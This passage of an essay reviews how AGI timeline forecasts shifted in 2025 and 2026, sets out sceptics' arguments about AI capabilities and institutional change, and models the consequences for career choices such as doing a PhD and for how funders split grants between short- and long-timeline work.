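Greenblatt gave detailed reasons for both of his changes. In Redwood Research's August 2025 essay, he explained that he had taken seriously the possibility of a large jump in 2025, but it hadn't happened. He now saw only about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and even then he expected full automation to take substantially longer. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress also made him more confident that the trend would last. A reader asked if he was reacting too strongly to GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible.

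By April 2026, AI models were instead doing better than expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 beat Greenblatt's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then beat his raised expectations. He had also run AI agents on programming projects that would take people years, and estimated that the agents did three to 12 months of useful work. He had thought that AI's time horizon on such easily checked tasks was about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looked about 20 times as long. He had gathered this evidence himself, so he wasn't simply following the change in mood.

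The forecasters who predicted the fastest progress had the most reason to lengthen their timelines when progress in 2025 fell short of their predictions. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Forecasters as a whole had slightly overestimated progress, and Epoch AI concluded that they shouldn't change their views much as a group, but that some individuals should.

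People outside the safety community also shortened their timelines. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that even long-standing sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had come to expect AI that could replace a human worker to arrive in about ten years. They used to think it was decades away, if it came at all. Neither Marcus nor LeCun is likely to have deferred to people with short timelines, so their change suggests that the evidence had shifted.

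### Signs of a late response

AI researchers in general have often shortened their timelines too late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 these researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they moved the forecast to 2025, although AI could arguably already do it.

Skilled forecasters may also have been late to shorten their timelines. In late 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The average of its eight members' median dates was 2041, so its chance of AGI within the original 20 years had risen to about 50%.

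Samotsvety attributed this partly to having had more time to think. Some members had also relied less on general base rates, such as how often ambitious technologies succeed, and more on how AI progress might go year by year. The group mentioned using the latest models, the applications people were building with them, and Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. The investment was news, but if members had already expected models about that good, being impressed when they used them is the late reaction Carlsmith describes. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the revisions of November 2026.

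Repeated surprises in the same direction are another sign that people updated too late. If Greenblatt had adjusted fully to Opus 4.5, he should have been about as likely to find the next model disappointing as impressive, so one more pleasant surprise is only weak evidence that he adjusted too little. But many of Todd's forecasts were too slow, on different measures, which suggests that even people who expected fast progress adjusted too little.

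### What the reversals of 2025 and 2026 can show

FutureSearch compared 15 forecasts by well-known people and groups that used roughly similar definitions of AGI. Most of the forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved later, including those of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus and Dario Amodei, and only Todd's moved earlier. Every forecast revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

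These reversals count against the idea that the community accepts only evidence for short timelines. People who predicted early AGI to signal their loyalty would not have announced later dates. Forecasters also did not always move together. In February 2025, at the height of excitement over reasoning models, the Metaculus forecast was earlier than in December, while Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He credited an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, but suspected that it had persuaded him because returns from training larger models had already seemed to be slowing.

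People had good reasons to lengthen their timelines. 80,000 Hours recalls that many had hoped training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them better at messier work, such as organising an event. That mostly didn't happen. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' gains also seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and companies didn't have enough chips to keep multiplying thinking time at that rate. The passing of time without AGI may have contributed too, since one such year would push the invented forecaster's median back by about a year and a half.

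Even so, measured progress hadn't slowed. Epoch's capabilities index had been rising about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Forecasters who had expected AI to speed up further could still reasonably lengthen their timelines, but those who lengthened theirs because they thought progress had stalled were wrong. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion probably overshot in both directions, first towards calm by October 2025 and then towards urgency in February 2026, when part of the excitement was self-reinforcing hype.

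We can't tell from the reversals how much of each swing was copying, because people in an information cascade can change direction after public news as quickly as people who weigh the evidence themselves. The people who explained their revisions mostly pointed to particular results or errors in their models. There is no such explanation for the swings in the Metaculus date, which moved about three and a half years later and then three years earlier.

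## Arguments for longer timelines and how the community received them

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2026, but some researchers looked at the same results and still expect AGI to take much longer. Some doubt that current methods can produce it. Others expect AI to become very capable but think companies and governments will be slow to change in response. A new mathematical proof might answer a doubt about capability, but it provides little evidence about how fast institutions change.

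### Whether language models can have new ideas

TsviBT, who accused many people of adopting short timelines before learning the arguments for them, puts his own median for AGI at around 2075. In 2025 he debated the alignment researcher Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. At the start of the debate, Demski put the chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029 at about 50%. TsviBT put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%.

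TsviBT argued that general intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how minds learn, and that computers don't contain those ideas by default. TsviBT saw no strong evidence that researchers had found most of them, and concluded that forecasts of artificial general intelligence should spread probability over many decades.

Language models already do many things that once seemed to need general intelligence. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT argues that these successes should make us think both that the models are more intelligent than we expected and that the tasks need less intelligence than we thought, but that people draw only the first conclusion. Someone who talks fluently about an abstract branch of mathematics can usually recognise its ideas in an unfamiliar setting, but a model that produces the same sentences may not be able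 to.

He cares most about whether AI can arrive at ideas by itself. He says children largely work out what a chair is on their own and then learn the word for it. Models learn from text, which leaves out most of the failed attempts that precede a finished thought. He also distrusts benchmarks because their tasks tend to be short, similar to one another and easy to score.

Demski answered that companies had kept finding ways past the limits of their methods. A model that imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on answers a program can check raises it further. Demski expected new weaknesses to appear, but developers can keep trying until they fix them. He also worried that people would redefine creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do.

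He also thought AI might speed up research even if it wasn't creative. A professor's idea can take 30 years of graduate students' work to build and test. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea in the field. TsviBT replied that most scientists never have the kind of idea AGI needs, and that working three times as fast on the wrong approach doesn't help.

By the end Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He had concluded that his forecast required either one or two more major changes in training methods, or enough progress from scaling before the money ran out around 2028. But he had said at the start that his timelines depended on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after talking to TsviBT and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. His lower estimate may therefore be partly due to having just talked to TsviBT,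 and not only to TsviBT's arguments.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

TsviBT listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as those people come up with
- do insightful science on their own
- perform as well as the models of the time with 300 times less training data

In the 2025 dialogue, Demski complained that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. AI has since solved several famous problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture in geometry. In July, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when a function's output determines its input (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem took 88 hours. These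 results show that AI can now overcome the weakness Demski described, at least on some very hard problems.

These results don't refute TsviBT's first prediction, because he had asked for new concepts rather than proofs before any of them appeared. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledging that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

The geometry result fits Demski's expectation that AI could get a long way by combining what people already know. According to Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the model worked through the possible ways to disprove the conjecture until one succeeded, and everything the disproof needed was already in the mathematical literature. Mathematicians had missed it partly because most of them thought the conjecture was true, and partly because it used a technique from a distant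 branch of the subject.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that this may be enough to automate AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand things. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did. If most advances in AI are like that, AI could make them without the originality TsviBT is looking for. But if AGI needs an idea unlike anything in the literature, TsviBT's doubt remains. We can't tell from the proofs which is true, because they were all for questions that people had already asked.

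Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a position between the two. He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on large numbers of chips. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature.

One commenter on the 2025 dialogue was also sceptical of short timelines, but thought TsviBT had missed the best argument for doubt, which was that models were very bad at pursuing a goal over many steps, such as finishing a Pokémon game or running a vending machine. The commenter would change their mind if AI's time horizon on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours, and had offered the *AI 2027* team a bet on it, which the team hadn't accepted. METR's estimates reached that range in 2026, though on tidier tasks than the commenter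 may have had in mind. TsviBT had said he wouldn't be very surprised if AI could soon do jobs like managing vending machines, so a result that persuaded the commenter would not persuade him.

### Whether better software is enough

Ege Erdil argued for timelines of decades on economic grounds. In his view, AI progress needs, as well as clever algorithms, chips, data and experience of real work, which an economy takes time to supply. He therefore doubts that AI could set off an explosion of progress just by improving its own software.

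Whether it could depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that research speeds up in proportion to the software's efficiency. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months:

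| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 26 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |

Two people could therefore agree that AI will soon do all AI research and still disagree by decades about what happens next. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, says the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in a runaway loop. He gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

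The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is what one would expect early in such a loop. But if Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments helped, Anthropic's experience doesn't show what AI could do with a fixed number of chips. Chips are also scarce. Wiblin reports that the price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip rose 50% in about half a year, and that the number of machines for printing advanced chips is growing only about 20% a year.

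Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, still much later than Kokotajlo's. But he gives a one in five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and the two men agreed that this was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil also made predictions that people can check sooner. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

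### Learning on the job

In a June essay, Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) argued that language models don't get better at a job as they do it, the way people do, and that this lack of continual learning would hold back progress towards AGI. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for producing his podcast. He thought big companies were slow to adopt AI because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, while some people blamed unadventurous managers. He predicted slow economic effects because he doubted the models' capabilities.

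Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models particular skills, such as building financial models in Excel. He saw little point in teaching models those skills in advance if the companies were close to AI that could learn like a person.

By then programmers had begun to trust AI agents with substantial projects. Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning that could explain this. He thinks more training made each step reliable enough for models to complete long tasks. A small gain in reliability can look like a new ability. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time.

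AI still struggles with messier work. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm whose AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. This result is consistent with Patel's original concern, though many new cafés run by people fail too.

Early in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, because he now thought that AI could automate AI research without continual learning, and that the resulting progress would soon produce AI as good as the best experts in every field. He still thought continual learning mattered. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work.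 Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped him with significant parts of the November essay, so Patel's new date isn't independent of that group's forecasts.

### How fast institutions change

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around them.

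In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence.

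The mathematical results are weak evidence about this view, since a proof can be correct without any institution changing. Adoption is better evidence, but it is mixed. By Wiblin's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 700% over the six months before July 2026, which shows that many customers did not wait decades to buy AI. But as Todd noted, AI has had no large effect on employment so far.

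A forecaster can also expect AGI soon but its effects much later. In a 2026 discussion at Astral Codex Ten, a commenter challenged someone who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and thought AI would probably be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. The commenter said this person should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. That doesn't follow, because if AI took over 5% of those jobs each year after AGI arrived, a 25% chance of AGI would imply an expected loss of only about 1% of them in the first year.

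Slow institutions are a stronger reason to expect delays in AI's economic effects than in AGI itself. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or other businesses to adopt its products, so Narayanan and his colleagues could be right about most of the economy even if Kokotajlo is right about AI companies.

### A date for reconsidering

Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and left in 2018. In mid-2025, Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that the community pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 "feels basically like it does today". Valentine suspected that some people were projecting old emotional pain onto AI, so that disaster would always seem to be getting closer without arriving.

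The leading reply objected to the date, because most people with fairly short timelines expected AGI in the 2030s. For example, the hypothetical forecaster described earlier gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so she is 90% confident that it won't, while a sceptic might be 99% confident. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the odds should shift towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1.

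The year 2027 has since become a better test of some people's views. Kokotajlo now thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year. If it doesn't, that should about double the odds that someone who had thought it very unlikely was right rather than Kokotajlo.

Valentine's condition is still hard to judge, and Valentine admitted not knowing how to define it precisely and asked readers to help. AI has changed so much since mid-2025 that January 2028 is unlikely to feel the same in every respect. But Valentine was also asking whether warnings would keep getting more urgent without a disaster, and that could still happen. Unless the two sides agree on a definition beforehand, both will be able to claim in 2028 that they were right.

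### Whether the community listened

The community paid some attention to these arguments. Ten later posts and comments link to the dialogue between TsviBT and Demski. TsviBT wrote six of them, but the most popular is someone else's review of AI in 2025, which received 248 points on LessWrong. Patel's June 2025 essay has 1,454 likes in the Dwarkesh Podcast archive, compared with 339 for a later interview headlined "AGI is still a decade away". Those likes show that doubts about short timelines had a large audience, but not how many of the readers worked on AI safety.

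Critics also got detailed answers, such as Mowshowitz's response to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. The debate continued in the comments on Mowshowitz's posts. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), wrote that he was more certain than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI, though he gave about a 20% chance that they would still transform the world or cause a catastrophe.

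Some forecasters have adopted the sceptics' distinctions. In 2026 Redwood Research made a separate forecast for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expected AI to have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on such tasks by the end of that year, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, warns against plans that fail if it takes longer.

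Funders may have been less responsive. TsviBT argues that even if the community's timelines were correct, funders who each chose the projects that looked best on those timelines would leave slower work unfunded. He has a financial interest, since he raises money for the Berkeley Genomics Project, but his argument doesn't depend on when he expects AGI. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI is more than 20 years away also has reason to want some money spent on that possibility.

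## Career and education advice based on short timelines

A student who doesn't know when AGI will arrive still has to decide whether to start a five-year doctorate, while a funder with the same uncertainty can pay for both quick and slow projects. Since late 2024, several advisers have told people how to plan for AGI within a few years, and some later changed the forecasts behind their advice.

### A guide for three-year timelines

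In December 2024, Nikola Jurkovic published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, partly for readers who might have been disoriented by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The guide drew on workshops with about 50 participants. It assumed, without defending the date, a median of 2027 for AI that could do 95% of the remote work people did in 2022.

Most of the advice followed from the idea that people should work only on what they must finish before AGI arrives, because AGI can do the rest. Jurkovic told readers to write down what they would do by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and to "speedrun everything". Someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to earn credentials should consider applying to a leading AI company straight away. Researchers outside those companies should multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company will use the results. A rough test of that chance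 was whether the company's staff would share the work on their Slack.

Jurkovic also expected the government to impose strict security on AI research, so the guide advised people to avoid drugs, debt and unnecessary foreign contacts in case they needed a security clearance. It also warned against overwork, on the grounds that sustainable habits are much the same over three years as over ten.

A reader asked how one person could make any difference if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that short timelines might make the problem harder to influence, but that each new person would add a larger share of the total effort.

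In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic added a note moving the median timeline to the end of 2029. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Jurkovic moved it back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The advice under these notes stayed the same.

A sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), assumes a much shorter horizon. It argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to be useful within 6 to 12 months, and should probably switch. Jurkovic recommends that they lobby AI companies or the California government for a pause or a much slower pace, and turn to Congress or the Trump administration if a major incident occurs. Technical researchers outside the companies are advised to measure how far AI has automated research and to investigate incidents. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment, in case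 superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In March 2025, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go well. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, called it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030. Short timelines were one reason for the change. The charity had also ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and wanted to influence AGI before governments had settled on laws.

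80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes the shift as "taking a bet". The charity would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher bar for listing such jobs on its job board. It acknowledged that this would leave other causes more neglected. *80000 Hours pivots to AI*, a post on the EA Forum, complained that the charity had not warned or consulted the people affected. One reader wanted it to commit in advance to return to its broader work if, for example, AI models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it would identify signs that the plan was going wrong, but named none in the announcement.

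After January 2026, the charity replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade". According to a footnote, the charity now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Other forecasters were moving their predicted dates earlier at about that time.

The advice to individuals was more cautious than the change in strategy. 80,000 Hours suggested that people check whether their actions fit their own timelines and consider work that has results sooner, but it didn't think everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI. In September 2026, its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed nine AI-focused paths, including hardware, advocacy and grantmaking, and the site still recommended journalism and preventing pandemics. Benjamin Todd, the charity's co-founder, had rewritten its career book for the age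 of AI that spring. In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Qureshi (2026) quotes Todd as saying he felt less stressed after working out what he could do and doing his best.

### Whether to stay at university

In *How do I plan my life*, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 was considering dropping out of a computer science degree. The student cited a prediction market that gave AGI a 48% chance of arriving before 2028, and worried that even current AI would make programming jobs scarce. They wanted to help with AI safety but couldn't finish a doctorate before 2031. Dropping out would save time but would leave them in the same difficult job market without a degree.

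*What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests an indefinite strike by school pupils to demand a pause in AI development. Jurkovic would first talk to their parents and consider the effect on their education, "because timelines might be long after all".

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue a doctorate if timelines are short. In a June 2026 talk at Stanford, the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said that AGI might arrive within three years and that the usual path from doctorate to tenure was no longer a safe choice. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports his warning that a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of a researcher's work. He advised young researchers to pick topics that benefit from growing computing power and to use AI without letting it think for them.

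*On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026) tells students at MIT that this is one of the most exciting times to start a PhD. Isola argues that doctoral students can change direction when their field does, and that people will still need years to understand a subject deeply. To someone who has heard that AI will cure cancer in N years, he replies, "What if N years becomes 10N?" Isola and Sohl-Dickstein both have an interest in what students decide, since Isola's laboratory depends on doctoral students and Sohl-Dickstein's employer might hire the same people.

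*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a doctorate in Germany, is aimed at people entering AI safety. It says that a doctorate takes three to seven years, often makes students unhappy, and keeps them away from companies' computing power and unreleased models. It also argues that most academic papers change nothing outside academia. Degrees also matter little in machine learning, and the heads of interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. One commenter disagreed, saying that a doctorate is the easiest way for a new researcher to get funding and that students can join fellowships and training programmes during it.

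The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave argues the opposite in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He thinks the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research, and that many complaints about doctorates apply to any open-ended research. But he doesn't recommend a doctorate for most safety jobs, and he thinks someone who wants to become very good at running experiments should join a strong team as an engineer. The two essays therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither is much help to a student who hasn't decided which kind of job they want.

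### When skipping a doctorate pays off

Lena, a hypothetical researcher, can start work in AI safety now and contribute one unit a year. If she does a doctorate first, she contributes half a unit a year for five years and two units a year after that. Either way, her work stops mattering once AGI arrives.

| | AGI in 4 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the doctorate | 4 × 1 = 4 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
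| Do the doctorate | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 5 × 0.5 + 10 × 2 = 22.5 |

Skipping the doctorate gains her 2 units if AGI comes in four years and loses her 7.5 if it takes 15. If *p* is the probability of the four-year case, skipping is better when:

2*p* > 7.5(1 − *p*), so *p* > 79%

If work in the four-year case counts three times as much, perhaps because fewer people will have had time to prepare, the gain becomes 6 units and the threshold falls to 56%.

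These thresholds are high. The median respondent in a February 2026 poll of safety leaders gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, and 80,000 Hours gives less than 50%. Jurkovic's latest median is only about a year away, which implies more than a 50% chance within four years. Lena might reasonably skip the doctorate if she trusted that forecast and accepted the triple weight.

Her decision also depends heavily on the other numbers. Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the original example alone:

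| Changed assumption | Skipping wins if the four-year case is more likely than |
|---|---|
| Without a doctorate, Lena improves to 1.5 units a year after five years | 56% |
| She contributes 0.8 units a year during the doctorate | 92% |
| She leaves the doctorate after two years if AGI is clearly close | 88% |
| She works first and starts a doctorate after four years if AGI hasn't arrived | 67% |
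| Each year's work is worth less as the field grows by 15% a year | 36% |

Gleave's argument affects the first row. If jobs train research leaders nearly as well as doctorates do, Lena gives up much less by skipping hers. Combining that assumption with the triple weight lowers the threshold to 29%, close to what the typical safety leader believed.

The last row assumes that one person's contribution is worth less when more people are doing similar work. The number of full-time AI safety workers has recently grown by about 40% a year, so even 15% may be too low for the next few years. But a larger field also needs more people who can lead teams, which could make a doctorate more valuable.

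The example also assumes that nobody else would have done Lena's work. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that a safety organisation that turns her down will probably hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas a university might give her place to someone who doesn't. If the other candidate would have done half as much as Lena, her job adds only half a unit a year, and skipping the PhD gains her nothing even if AGI arrives in four years.

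Using only two dates also exaggerates how much the choice matters. Lena's two totals are equal if AGI takes seven and a half years. Skipping the doctorate comes out 1.5 units ahead if AGI takes six years and 1.5 units behind if it takes nine. 80,000 Hours places much of its probability in or near this range, where a good supervisor or a bad job could easily matter more than the date.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* reached a similar conclusion some years ago. It advised students to give more weight to finding work that suits them than to the median forecast. One reader replied that someone who plans for early AGI can change course if it doesn't come, but someone who plans for late AGI may find out too late to adjust. In Lena's case this is a reason to work first and do the doctorate later, provided a university will still admit her.

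### Saving and investing

Whether short timelines are a reason to save more or less depends on the outcome people expect from AGI. Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, describes what someone who cares mainly about their own life might do. If they expect AGI to kill everyone, they should enjoy themselves and save only a little for retirement. If they expect the owners of capital to keep all the gains, they should earn as much as they can while employers still pay for human work. Mironov notes that the second plan is contested, because savings might be too small to help or property rights might not survive.

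In a 2024 guide, Jurkovic told readers to invest with AGI in mind but was unsure what money would be good for after superintelligence. Forecasting AI well also doesn't guarantee good returns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, runs a hedge fund that bet on AI. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) reports that the fund lost an estimated $30 billion in July. On education, Aschenbrenner advises his sisters to study the classics.

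### What a wrong guess costs

If AGI comes late, someone who skipped a doctorate can't become a professor without going back for one, and may find it harder to persuade officials or get promoted in some organisations. If many people followed the same advice, they would also create a shortage that none of them would notice by considering only their own career. If Gleave is right about how research leaders learn, the field could have plenty of junior staff in the mid-2030s but too few people to direct them.

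Burnout is another risk. A reader who took on three years of unusually hard work in December 2024 would have learned 14 months later that Jurkovic expected that period to last nearly four more years. Jurkovic had advised against working that way, but Mironov tells those who care about humanity's future that they "need to work really hard now". Staying at university may also be risky, since *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* suggests that doctorates often harm students' mental health.

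Waiting also has drawbacks. A five-year doctorate that starts in autumn 2026 ends in 2031, and if AGI arrives in 2028, the student will have spent the most important years preparing. Advisers can also be too slow, as Todd was even in an article where critics said he had fallen for company hype.

People can limit these losses by deciding in advance when to reconsider. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by a former doctoral student who planned from the outset to review the decision later and leave if the PhD wasn't working, which made quitting easier. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes a similar review for the whole community and compares it to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level. A fixed review date also keeps people from changing plans every time a new model comes out.

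### What people did with the advice

Nobody seems to have tracked how many readers of these guides left university, turned down a doctorate or changed jobs. According to a Hoover Institution biography of Todd, 80,000 Hours has helped more than 3,000 people find careers tackling pressing problems, but that figure covers every cause and includes many years when the charity's timelines were longer. The safety field is growing, but its growth doesn't show whether people joined because of short timelines or what they gave up.

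In individual accounts, timelines influence people's career decisions but don't always settle them. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years and was considering engineering instead of a doctorate. That median is twice Lena's break-even point, so by her numbers the timeline alone would have been a weak reason to switch. The person who left the German doctorate gave other reasons, saying they were unhappy and unproductive and had stopped believing in their work's impact.

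Gleave noticed that people in AI safety were often surprised that he was doing a doctorate, which suggests that the community already leaned against doctorates. But newcomers also get advice that doesn't depend on timelines. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) summarized the advice she had received, mostly at a conference in Oxford in September, as "Do things. Ideally with other people."

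### Who pays when the forecast changes

Jurkovic and 80,000 Hours both openly corrected their forecasts by adding notes, but a reader who has already left university can't reverse that decision as easily. The risk of acting on a wrong forecast is greatest for young people, who have the fewest qualifications and savings to fall back on. Jurkovic, who feels lucky to have been born early enough to have a career before superintelligence, acknowledges part of this imbalance.

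Bets could make advisers share some of the risk. A reader offered Jurkovic a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by mid-2029, Jurkovic's median estimate at the time. Jurkovic declined, partly because money might be worthless afterwards or nobody might be alive to collect it. That is a sensible reason to refuse, but without a bet, the adviser has little to lose except reputation.

Advisers can reduce the risk by recommending steps that people can reverse. A student can apply for safety jobs while still enrolled, and some universities will hold a place for a year. An experienced policy worker who follows Jurkovic's November advice and lobbies California for a pause can change course fairly easily, and might lose a year if the pause never comes. An undergraduate who leaves a degree for the same campaign would lose much more.

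## Effects on research agendas and funding

A funder who pays for both quick and slow projects still has to decide how much to spend on each. Many people in the safety community think preparing for early AGI deserves more effort than its probability alone would suggest, and several research groups have changed their plans partly for that reason. Other reasons for the changes were that some research programmes failed and more interesting models became available to study.

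### The leverage argument

In the comments under a 2026 EA Forum essay on broad timelines, Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on short timelines, though he gave only a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years. He reasoned that if AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work adds more to the total, and the danger is probably greater. It is also easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and he thinks people reason better about events that feel close.

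An older version puts numbers on the argument. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it takes 20 to 70. He assumed that doubling the total work on a problem of unknown difficulty always adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One extra researcher then matters ten times as much in a field a tenth the size. This gives:

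Value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for later AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if AI is later ÷ total work if AI is early)

Relevance is how useful today's work will be when AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues for estimates, and the medians multiplied to about 3.3 (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). By these estimates, work for early AI was about three times as valuable as work for later AI, even though his colleagues thought later AI was between four and five times as likely.

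His other model gave the opposite answer, that work for later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. It assumes that work done now attracts more people, so a 1% boost today still means 1% more work decades later, which removes most of early AI's advantage. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The guesses also varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153.

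In 2015, "soon" meant by 2035, and the median date safety leaders gave in February 2026 falls within that period. People who now use the argument to favour work that pays off within two to five years can use its method, but they would need different numbers.

### Dividing a budget

The rule is to give each grant to the case where this product is highest:

Probability × importance × marginal effect

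Importance is how much good safety work could achieve in that case, and marginal effect is how much one more grant would add. Suppose Priya, an invented funder, has 100 equal grants to give. She sees a 25% chance that AGI comes early and a 75% chance that it comes late, and thinks safety work matters twice as much in the early case because the danger is greater. She expects other funders to pay for 50 grants that would help in the early case and 200 that would help in the late one. Using Cotton-Barratt's assumption, she sets the marginal effect at one divided by the number of grants already planned. Her first grant is worth:

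Early: 0.25 × 2 × 1/50 = 0.010

Late: 0.75 × 1 × 1/200 = 0.004

She funds early projects first, and each one makes the next less valuable. Once she has given 90 grants to the early case and 10 to the late one, the next grant would be equally valuable in either. Most of her money therefore goes to the early case, which she thinks is only 25% likely.

| Changed assumption | Early grants | Late grants |
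|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 |
| Work matters equally in both cases | 38 | 62 |
| Early AGI is only 10% likely | 14 | 86 |
| Other funders will pay for 140 early grants and 110 late ones | 0 | 100 |

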